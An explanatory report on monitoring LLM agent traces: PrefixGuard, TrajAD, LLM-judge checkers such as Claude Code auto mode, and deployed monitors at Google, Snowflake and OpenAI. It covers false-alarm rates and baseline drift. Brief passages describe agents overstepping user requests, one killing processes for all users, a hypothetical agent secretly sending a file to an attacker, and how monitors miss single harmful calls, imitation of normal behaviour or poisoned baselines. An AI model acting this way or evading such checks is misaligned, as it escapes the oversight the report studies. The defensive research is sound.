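PCA flags run X because it has an edit without a test. It misses a run in which the agent tests before editing, because the counts are the same as in run A. It also misses the endless loop, because edits and tests still occur equally often. The counts have no column for the new linter, so the detector ignores any use of it.

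*Improving log-based anomaly detection through learned adaptive filter* (2025) states the common view that traditional methods are faster than neural networks but less accurate, and that they perform worse when new event types appear. In *Try with Simpler*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether new event types cause most of the accuracy gap. Their version of PCA, SemPCA, represents each event type by the meanings of its words instead of an arbitrary number. It averages the words' pretrained embeddings, giving more weight to informative words, so a new event type is placed near similar ones.

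Yang and colleagues compared SemPCA with ordinary PCA, a clustering method and four neural detectors, including DeepLog. They used HDFS, BGL, Spirit and two sets of logs from working systems, one at a university and one at a car manufacturer. SemPCA's average F1 was 0.959. The best neural detector, LogRobust, scored 0.983, but it learns from labelled anomalies, which SemPCA doesn't need. SemPCA trained in less than a five-thousandth of the time the neural detectors took, and its results were more stable with little training data.

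These scores come from SemPCA's own developers, and three of the five datasets are the kind on which simple methods already do well. Still, the result fits the finding that an unseen action's spelling or meaning carries useful information. Much of neural detectors' advantage on changing logs may come from how they represent events, and a much simpler detector can use the same representation.

### PrefixGuard: predicting failure from agent traces

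Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, provide a comparison on the traces of LLM agents. PrefixGuard reads a run while it is still in progress and estimates the risk that it will fail. The traces come from 17 agent programs and 39 language models on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Traces | Tasks | Successful runs | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using websites | 6,047 | 812 | 22.4% | 9.3 |
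| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 10,832 | 392 | 66.3% | 15.5 |
| SkillsBench | Varied tasks with written guidance | 10,951 | 89 | 27.5% | 32.4 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 34,397 | 89 | 32.2% | 36.9 |

On three of the benchmarks, most runs fail, so an anomaly detector can find failures there only if the successful runs resemble each other more than they resemble the failed ones.

PrefixGuard works in five stages:

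1. It converts each step into a record with seven fields: metadata, observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status. A language model proposes how to extract the fields from each benchmark's format, using 12 example steps. The mapping then stays fixed, so scoring a run needs no language model.
2. It turns the record into 4,096 numbers, one for each of a set of words and word pairs. Each number reflects how often the term occurs in the record, with less weight for terms that are common everywhere.
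3. A small network assigns the step to one of 16 categories, or 32 for TerminalBench, by giving each category a probability.
4. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a simple type of recurrent network, reads these probabilities step by step and outputs a risk.
5. A separate procedure builds a finite automaton from the most likely category at each step, so that an operator can follow the path of a run.

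The network in stage 3 learns the categories by training together with the GRU. It groups steps in whatever way helps to predict failure, so very different actions can share a category. An unfamiliar tool's name may contain no word from the fixed list, but the network can still use the familiar words in the tool's arguments and results, so it doesn't treat the tool as an unknown symbol.

The training labels come only from whether each run succeeded. For a run of T steps and a warning horizon H, the target at step *t* is

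*p*ₜ = 1 if the run failed and T − *t* ≤ H, and 0 otherwise.

If a run fails after 20 steps and the horizon H is 3, the target is 1 at steps 17 to 20. With an infinite horizon, it is 1 at every step of a failed run. Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon, and repeated the training three times from different random starting points.

The alarm threshold was the risk level that about 10% of successful runs in a separate calibration set exceeded at least once. For WebArena, at most 12 of the 136 successful calibration runs could exceed it.

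### Outcomes helped most on command-line tasks

Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with four baselines. They trained three of them, LogBERT, DeepLog and PCA, only on successful runs. They trained the fourth, an LSTM (the type of recurrent network DeepLog uses), on the same failure labels as PrefixGuard. This LSTM represents each step only by the tool's name and the status of the result. They also tested PrefixGuard with parts removed. The table gives the AUPRC for H = 3. Random guessing would score an AUPRC equal to the share of steps with a target of 1.

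| Detector | WebArena | τ²-Bench | SkillsBench | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.298 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.070 |
| LogBERT | 0.293 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.081 |
| DeepLog | 0.360 | 0.303 | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| PCA on action counts | 0.440 | 0.427 | 0.246 | 0.122 |
| LSTM trained on outcomes | 0.483 | 0.618 | 0.468 | 0.489 |
| Full records, order ignored | 0.776 | 0.745 | 0.530 | 0.547 |
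| PrefixGuard | 0.836 | 0.699 | 0.591 | 0.556 |
| PrefixGuard's GRU without categories | 0.829 | 0.760 | 0.625 | 0.580 |

DeepLog and the LSTM are similar networks, but the LSTM learned from failed runs as well as successful ones. On TerminalBench, the LSTM's AUPRC was 0.489, compared with 0.100 for DeepLog. PrefixGuard, which uses a GRU and reads full records instead of tool names, reached 0.580. On WebArena, the full records made the larger difference, raising AUPRC from 0.483 to 0.829. The networks also differ in size and training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of each change. For example, PrefixGuard trained for 24 passes over the data, compared with 3 for the LSTM.

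The order of steps contributed less. PrefixGuard beat the detector that ignores order, which averages the word weights of all steps so far, in only 9 of the 24 settings. A recurrent network's advantage over averaging was largest when failure was close. Averaging did about as well when the detector only had to predict whether a run would eventually fail. The content of the steps is often enough to predict whether a run will fail, and the order of recent steps seems to help mainly with predicting when.

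Sorting steps into categories slightly reduced accuracy. Averaged over all horizons, the GRU's AUPRC was 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher without categories, depending on the benchmark. PrefixGuard uses categories anyway because an automaton requires discrete symbols.

### What the alarms caught

AUPRC measures how well a method ranks individual steps, but an operator needs to know how many failed runs trigger an alarm. The next table shows the share of failed runs caught, with the share of successful runs flagged in brackets. The thresholds were set with a target of 10% false alarms, and the LSTM and PrefixGuard use H = 3.

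| Detector | WebArena | τ²-Bench | SkillsBench | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogBERT | 8.2% (6.4%) | 10.5% (9.7%) | 15.4% (10.0%) | 10.5% (9.7%) |
| DeepLog | 18.3% (7.4%) | 55.9% (12.0%) | 28.0% (10.3%) | 20.7% (8.0%) |
| PCA on action counts | 40.5% (11.1%) | 100% (8.7%) | 100% (9.9%) | 100% (6.9%) |
| LSTM trained on outcomes | 25.9% (8.6%) | 89.2% (9.4%) | 98.4% (9.6%) | 98.9% (8.6%) |
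| PrefixGuard | 51.4% (7.4%) | 99.7% (12.3%) | 74.1% (9.0%) | 96.4% (9.5%) |

LogBERT flagged failed runs only slightly more often than successful ones. DeepLog did better but caught more than half of the failed runs only on τ²-Bench. Averaged over all horizons, the LSTM caught at least 81% of failed runs on the last three benchmarks. PCA, which uses neither failure labels nor order, caught every failed run on three benchmarks.

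PCA had perfect recall, but its alarms were less useful because they came just before the end of a run. Huang and colleagues measure lead as the share of a run remaining at the first alarm, counting missed runs as zero. On TerminalBench, PCA's lead was 0.042, or about one and a half steps in a 37-step run, while PrefixGuard's was 0.224, or about eight steps.

Averaged over horizons, PrefixGuard's leads were between 0.15 and 0.39, and the baselines' were between 0.03 and 0.12. Much of that difference comes from the longer horizons. On WebArena, PrefixGuard's lead was 0.035 with H = 3, smaller than DeepLog's 0.052, but it rose to 0.401 with an infinite horizon.

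The actual false-alarm rates were often close to the 10% target but sometimes exceeded it. On τ²-Bench, PrefixGuard exceeded the target in every training run, with average rates from 10.8% to 13.1% depending on the horizon. The calibration method guarantees a rate of at most 10% only as an average over many possible calibration sets, and only if future successful runs come from the same source as the calibration runs.

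Unseen actions probably explain little of DeepLog's and LogBERT's poor results. Every task in the test data also occurs in the training data, so few combinations of tool and status are likely to have been new. The LSTM has an "unknown" symbol for combinations that did not occur in training, and Huang and colleagues describe no such symbol for DeepLog, LogBERT or PCA, but this difference probably had little effect.

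A better explanation is that many failed runs consist of ordinary steps. If an agent takes familiar steps but stops too early, a next-event model has little to flag. Huang and colleagues had AI agents review a sample of 500 failed runs for five kinds of problem; a run could have more than one. The most common were stopping with a problem still unresolved (160 runs), repeating a repair that did not work (119) and completing only part of the task (113). Repeated misuse of a tool occurred in 23 runs. The reviewers could not assess 147.

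Huang and colleagues also changed DeepLog, replacing its rule that accepts the *g* most likely events with the average surprisal. The old rule gave so few distinct scores that no threshold could stay within the false-alarm budget while still raising alarms.

### A language model as judge

Huang and colleagues also tested the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without examples or training, on 200 partial runs from each benchmark. Given the task and all steps so far, the model estimated the probability that the run would fail within the next three steps. Its AUPRC was 0.450 on WebArena, 0.396 on τ²-Bench, 0.080 on SkillsBench and 0.107 on TerminalBench. The model did about as well as PCA on three benchmarks and worse on SkillsBench, and this method requires a call to a large model at every step.

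The samples were small. At the overall rates, 200 partial runs from SkillsBench or TerminalBench would include only about 14 to 17 with a target of 1. The question was also unusually hard for a model without training, because the judge had to predict when the run would end as well as whether it would fail. It could recognise that a run would fail and still score poorly by predicting the failure too early. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model would recognise harmful actions.

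### What the automaton keeps and loses

PrefixGuard's automaton labels its transitions with the learned categories and gives each state a risk. If an action has no matching transition, the automaton moves to a default state instead of stopping the agent. Praetor's automaton labels its transitions with tool names and blocks any call that has no matching transition.

The procedure starts with a tree that contains every sequence of categories in the training runs. It then merges two points in the tree if their risks are close enough, and if the same holds for all the points that follow them:

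|*r*ᵤ − *r*ᵥ| ≤ √(½ ln(2/η)) × (1/√*n*ᵤ + 1/√*n*ᵥ)

Here *r* is the share of visits to a point that have a target of 1, *n* is the number of visits, and η is 0.05. With 100 visits to each point, the procedure allows a difference of 0.27. With 10,000 visits to each, it allows only 0.027, because more visits give more precise estimates of the two risks.

The automata had between 5 and 32 states on average and kept 90.9% of the GRU's AUPRC. The path a run takes through an automaton can help explain an alarm. In one τ²-Bench task, a customer's phone could not send picture messages. The failed run first reached a high-risk state at step 13 of 20, repeated its repairs and never changed the phone's network mode. A successful run of the same task began the same way but took a low-risk path after the agent checked the network mode.

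An operator can also combine the automaton with written rules. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules for the retail tasks in τ²-Bench, such as one requiring refunds to go to the original payment method or the customer's own gift card. At least one rule was broken in 19 of 94 failed runs and 21 of 265 successful ones. A detector trained only on outcomes would learn to treat those 21 successful runs as good behaviour.

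False alarms are hard to control when an automaton has few states. When Huang and colleagues set a threshold on the automaton's own risks, it never raised an alarm on WebArena. Depending on the automaton, 11% to 46% of the successful calibration runs reached the riskiest state, so raising an alarm there would have exceeded the allowed false-alarm rate. The threshold therefore had to be higher than that state's risk, which meant no state could trigger an alarm. On τ²-Bench and TerminalBench, the automaton usually caught about as many failed runs as the GRU, with fewer false alarms.

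### How far the agent results carry over

PrefixGuard had an advantage over DeepLog, LogBERT and PCA because it learned from thousands of failed runs. Its results show how much labels help, but they don't show that it is better at recognising departures from normal behaviour. An operator who has only logs of successful runs can't train PrefixGuard.

Having the same tasks in the training and test data probably helped too. SkillsBench and TerminalBench have 89 tasks each, with over a hundred runs per task. A model that uses the text of each step could learn which tasks agents usually fail and predict failure from the first few steps. Zavrak's detectors scored much better when training and test data shared tasks. Huang and colleagues did not test PrefixGuard on new tasks or new agents.

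PrefixGuard also predicts task failure, not attacks. If an agent completes the user's task but secretly sends a file to an attacker, the benchmark could still count the run as a success. If the training data included enough such runs, PrefixGuard would learn to give them low risk scores.

### Which approach suits which agent

A window store or automaton is a sensible first choice for an agent with a narrow job. Stide did about as well as the HMM on regular programs, and Praetor stopped a larger share of attacks on structured workflows than on varied work. A probabilistic model can rank unfamiliar sequences instead of treating them all alike, but DeepLog's results on agent traces show that it can rank them poorly when it uses only tool names and learns only from successful runs. For varied work, the content of the actions probably matters more than whether the detector is probabilistic.

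Simple methods have an advantage when data is limited. Stide needs one pass over the logs, and SemPCA stayed stable when training data was scarce, while a large network or a long window needs many more examples. Some data must also be held out to set the alarm threshold. Under PrefixGuard's calibration rule, a detector allowed a 10% false-alarm rate needs at least 9 successful runs before it can raise any alarms, and one allowed a 1% rate needs at least 99. An operator who has thousands of runs with known outcomes should use those labels, at least for predicting failure.

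If a person has to act on the alarm, a template gives the clearest reason for it, because it identifies the exact step that has no precedent. PrefixGuard is a compromise in which the GRU raises the alarm and the automaton shows the path that led to it. But on three of the benchmarks, the GRU flagged only between 64% and 88% of the steps that the automaton flagged, even though Huang and colleagues had chosen the automaton's alarm states to match the GRU's alarms.

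## How do deployed monitors cope, and how many of their alarms are real?

Serious incidents are rare, so most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its error rates look low. Suppose an operator runs a million agent sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 is bad. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of the 100 bad sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are real. In general,

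precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

where *b* is the share of sessions that are bad, *R* is the recall and *F* is the false-positive rate.

When *b* is small, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate, *F*. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision to only 1.0%, while cutting *F* to 0.1% would increase it to 8.3%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 11,000 normal sessions.

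Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. Beznosov's (2012) lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection*, reproduce Axelsson's example of a system with a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. If a detector catches all 20 and has a false-positive rate of 0.001%, two-thirds of its alarms are real, but at a rate of 0.1%, only about 2% are.

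Checking every step makes the problem worse in long sessions. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step and independent errors, the monitor flags about 18% of normal 200-step sessions (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If it still caught 90% of the bad sessions, about 1 alarm in 2,000 would be real. In practice, false positives tend to cluster within a session, so the same number of them would affect fewer sessions.

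Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, assumes that an analyst can check 12 alerts an hour. At that speed, an operator with 10,000 sessions a day and a 1% false-positive rate would need more than eight hours of an analyst's time each day to find about one bad session. Agent alarms may take longer to check. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports a survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI in which just over half of respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly.

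People also become less careful when most of what they check is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the study to support its own automatic checker, but an analyst with a long queue of false alarms would probably show a similar decline.

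### A statistical pass, then a language model

Monitors can reduce the work by running a lightweight detector on all traffic and a language model only on the sessions it flags. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which is in private preview, works this way. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical methods and small machine-learning models flag unusual sessions. A language model then evaluates each flagged session and gives an explanation for its verdict, and a further layer can examine individual tool calls.

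Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent with a tool called `list_inventory`. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly with different starting points until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule. The statistical pass flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The language model classifies the activity as systematic copying of the catalogue, and the system reports a critical case of resource exhaustion with a probability of 95%.

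That probability is the system's own estimate for one case, and Google Cloud's overview gives no measured recall or false-positive rate. An employee doing a stock check could produce the same log, so whether the alarm is real depends partly on what the user has permission to do.

The language model doesn't need a fixed list of actions, because it reads tool names, arguments and results as text and compares them with the request and the agent's role. It could classify the coding agent's first use of a linter as harmless even though no earlier log contains one. But it reads only what the statistical pass flags. That pass can compute call counts and repetition for any tool, even a new one, but a single harmful call barely changes these measures and so may never reach the language model. Exabeam's *Seeing the Invisible*, a vendor's description of its agent monitoring, lists first-time use of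 a tool as an anomaly. When the set of possible actions is open, that rule would send a lot of ordinary work to the language model.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured error rates for a related design that doesn't use a statistical baseline. A language model checks individual actions against rules in two stages, before the agent carries them out. It first answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the case again, this time reasoning in writing.

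| Stage | False positives in 10,000 real tool calls | Missed among 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | Missed among 1,000 artificial data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but also missed more of the dangerous actions. The system blocks an action only if it fails both checks, so the second check can only lower recall. The miss rate was measured on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

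A false-positive rate of 0.4% per call is still high for long sessions. If errors were independent, 55% of sessions with 200 checked calls would contain at least one false alarm. Anthropic reduces the disruption from false alarms by telling the agent why its action was blocked and letting it try something else. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

One customer, Gusto, reports that about 10% of its sessions include a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the checker is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a harmless session with 26 checked calls would have a 10% chance of including a false block.

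### Time, money and consistency

In *Trajectory Guard*'s tests, language models took more than 15 times as long as the small network to judge a trace. Anthropic's agent has to wait for its checker. Google avoids this delay by analysing logs separately from the running agent, so a finding can block a later call but not the one that caused the alarm.

The amount of computation the language model needs depends on how much text it reads. If it rereads the whole session after every step, it processes 20,100 steps over a 200-step session instead of 200. Storing earlier computations reduces this work. For example, Anthropic's reasoning stage reuses nearly all the processing of its input from the quick check.

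Consistency is harder to achieve. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again. A monitor with that problem could flag a session on one reading and clear it on the next.

Larger changes can occur when a provider updates a model without changing its name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) studied how an evaluator model influences agents that adapt to its judgements. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, a measure of this influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, with the same procedure and model name, it was zero in all eight runs. The paper describes a silent update as the only plausible explanation, but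 a technical fault could also produce an exact zero in every run.

### TrajAD: training a model to find the faulty step

A general language model may also be a poor judge of agent traces. The one that Huang and colleagues tested against PrefixGuard predicted failure no better than a detector that counts actions. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a model, TrajAD, specifically to recognise faulty traces and identify the first faulty step.

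Liu and colleagues' dataset covers 13 tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and the control of simulated bodies. They started with 37,625 expert traces from the existing AgentBank collection and had a language model check the reasoning in each; 34,436 passed. They then altered one step in each of these, for example by inserting a wrong argument or a needless loop, and had a language model write the rest of the run to fit the error. This produced 31,742 usable anomalous traces, each with a known faulty step, which they paired with the originals. Human reviewers of 500 samples agreed with the type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

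TrajAD is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. The baselines were similar models without this training. A model got credit for locating an error only if it named the right step and gave a description that roughly matched the actual error. Liu and colleagues required the description because models often guessed the right step without identifying what was wrong.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Error located |
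|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |

Training improved error localization far more than error detection. The largest baseline had only 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do without training. A larger model did not help within the range Liu and colleagues tested. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had an F1 of 79.0% after the same training.

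TrajAD could also detect anomalies in an unfamiliar kind of task. Liu and colleagues trained a version without the tasks involving simulated bodies. On those tasks, it had an F1 of 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for the version trained on all tasks, and it located 38.3% of the errors, compared with 52.5%. The small drop in F1 is encouraging for agents with open vocabularies, because the held-out tasks use different actions. However, a language model wrote the end of every anomalous trace in all five domains, so TrajAD may partly have learned to recognise that model's writing.

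Half of the traces used to test TrajAD were anomalous, so its published precision is much higher than it would be in practice. If the published precision and recall refer to the anomalous traces, TrajAD flagged about 17% of the normal ones. At that rate, if 1 in 100 traces were anomalous, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real.

Liu and colleagues intend TrajAD to check a run at regular intervals and, when it finds an error, return the agent to the step before it. Going back saves work when the agent has only edited a file, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

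### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

Test sets can't show how often alarms are real in daily use. In October 2026, the data company Snowflake published a review of alarms from its own internal monitoring. Its detector looks for dangerous activity, mainly misuse of agents for cyberattacks, and does not measure statistical rarity. The reviewers sorted 610 flagged sessions as follows:

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
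|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved cases were real, only 8.0% of the alarms would be. Snowflake reported these figures itself and warns that they do not represent accuracy in production. The reviewers examined only flagged sessions, so the figures exclude missed cases and can't be used to calculate the detector's recall. Snowflake also doesn't give the total number of sessions, which is needed to calculate the false-positive rate.

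Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The model's confidence did little to distinguish them from real cases. Reviewers had to find out who set the goal, whether the work was authorised, and what effect it had. A better model of action sequences would not solve this, because the sequence often doesn't record authorisation.

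Snowflake also describes a two-stage version that takes users' roles and permissions into account. In a trial with about 6,000 sessions from security testers, it initially found risky activity for every tester but raised no alerts after accounting for their permissions. In a control group of engineers with about 12,000 traces, it flagged three people. One alarm was real, since an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by ordinary software development that resembled network mapping.

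Snowflake now processes about 18,000 traces a day with this system and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36 a day. Reviewing 36 would take three hours at Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour. In the trials, three reasoning models also reviewed all the traces, including those the system had cleared, and people resolved the models' disagreements. Such a review could find cases the system missed, but Snowflake doesn't report how many it found.

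OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raises even fewer alarms relative to its traffic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of traces in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many caused by deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently, which is some evidence of good recall, but only for problems that people notice. A low number of alarms does not show that nothing went wrong, because an adversary can imitate normal behaviour.

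### When normal behaviour changes

Even a well-calibrated baseline becomes outdated when the agent changes. Suppose a new model version makes the coding agent reread each file after editing it, so that a typical run becomes list, read, edit, read, test, commit. Three of this run's four windows of length three are not in the baseline. A window matcher that flags any mismatch would raise an alarm on every such run, even though the agent has become more careful.

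New tools and instructions can have the same effect. *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a warning from the security vendor Sysdig that an agent may acquire a new skill or connection halfway through a job. A baseline from the morning may then no longer fit in the afternoon. Sysdig sells a product for this problem and gives no figures for how often it happens.

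Some studies have measured changes between model versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several of Anthropic's models on programming tasks in a small manual test. One wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper interprets this as a sign of an unannounced change, but ordinary randomness could also explain it.

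These tests measured changes in output, not the false alarms those changes cause in a monitor. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a large shift after an authorised software update, though in a parking service rather than an AI agent. The service's processor load had stayed between 22% and 52%, but after the update it often fell to zero or rose close to 100%. The detection system recognised the change about ten minutes later, because it waited for three separate tests to agree before recommending retraining.

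An operator can look for such changes before releasing an update. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the old and new versions on the same requests and measuring how often their outcomes differ:

D = P(*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*))

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* produces for request *x*, such as answering or refusing. The formula also works if *g* is whether the monitor raises an alarm. Since the same version can produce different outcomes for the same request, the operator should also run the old version twice and compare the results. If the two runs differ on 5% of requests, a D of 6% is little evidence of a change.

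*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. When the model version changes, the operator suspends the agent, discards the baseline and builds a new one before restarting the agent. This prevents alarms based on an outdated baseline, but the agent is unavailable in the meantime, and the operator must know that the provider has changed the model.

### How often to retrain

Some evidence on when to retrain comes from research on malware detection. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) distinguishes three options: never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, and retraining only when a test detects a change in the data. In the experiments in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), models retrained at fixed intervals were much more accurate on average than models that were never retrained, and retraining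 only after a detected change gave results comparable to retraining at fixed intervals.

These results don't carry over directly to agent monitors, because a malware classifier learns from labelled examples, while an anomaly detector usually treats all its new training logs as normal. Suppose the log contains each of the coding agent's three normal runs a hundred times, so that a commit straight after an edit scores 8.67 bits. If 20 runs that skip the test enter the log unnoticed, the score halves to 4.34 bits. A window matcher without a frequency threshold would accept the skipped test after one such run.

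Retraining too rarely has the opposite effect. One of the detectors in Schonlau and colleagues' study had a target false-positive rate of 1% but reached 6.7% on later data. In the example of 1 bad session in 10,000, that increase would reduce the share of alarms that are real from 0.9% to 0.13%. *METANOIA* (2025), an intrusion detector that learns continuously, tries to prevent such a rise in false positives by storing harmless items that it flagged.

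Human review can help decide what enters the baseline. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), which compares an agent's prompts with stored examples of good and bad ones, has users mark each alarm as true or false. A wrongly flagged prompt becomes an example of normal behaviour, and a correctly flagged one becomes an example of a problem. The system then tests the old and new sets of examples on 100 artificial prompts. Missed incidents don't enter the baseline automatically, but a user who wrongly dismisses an alarm adds bad behaviour to it. That mistake is easy to make when more than nine out of ten alarms are false, as in Snowflake's review.
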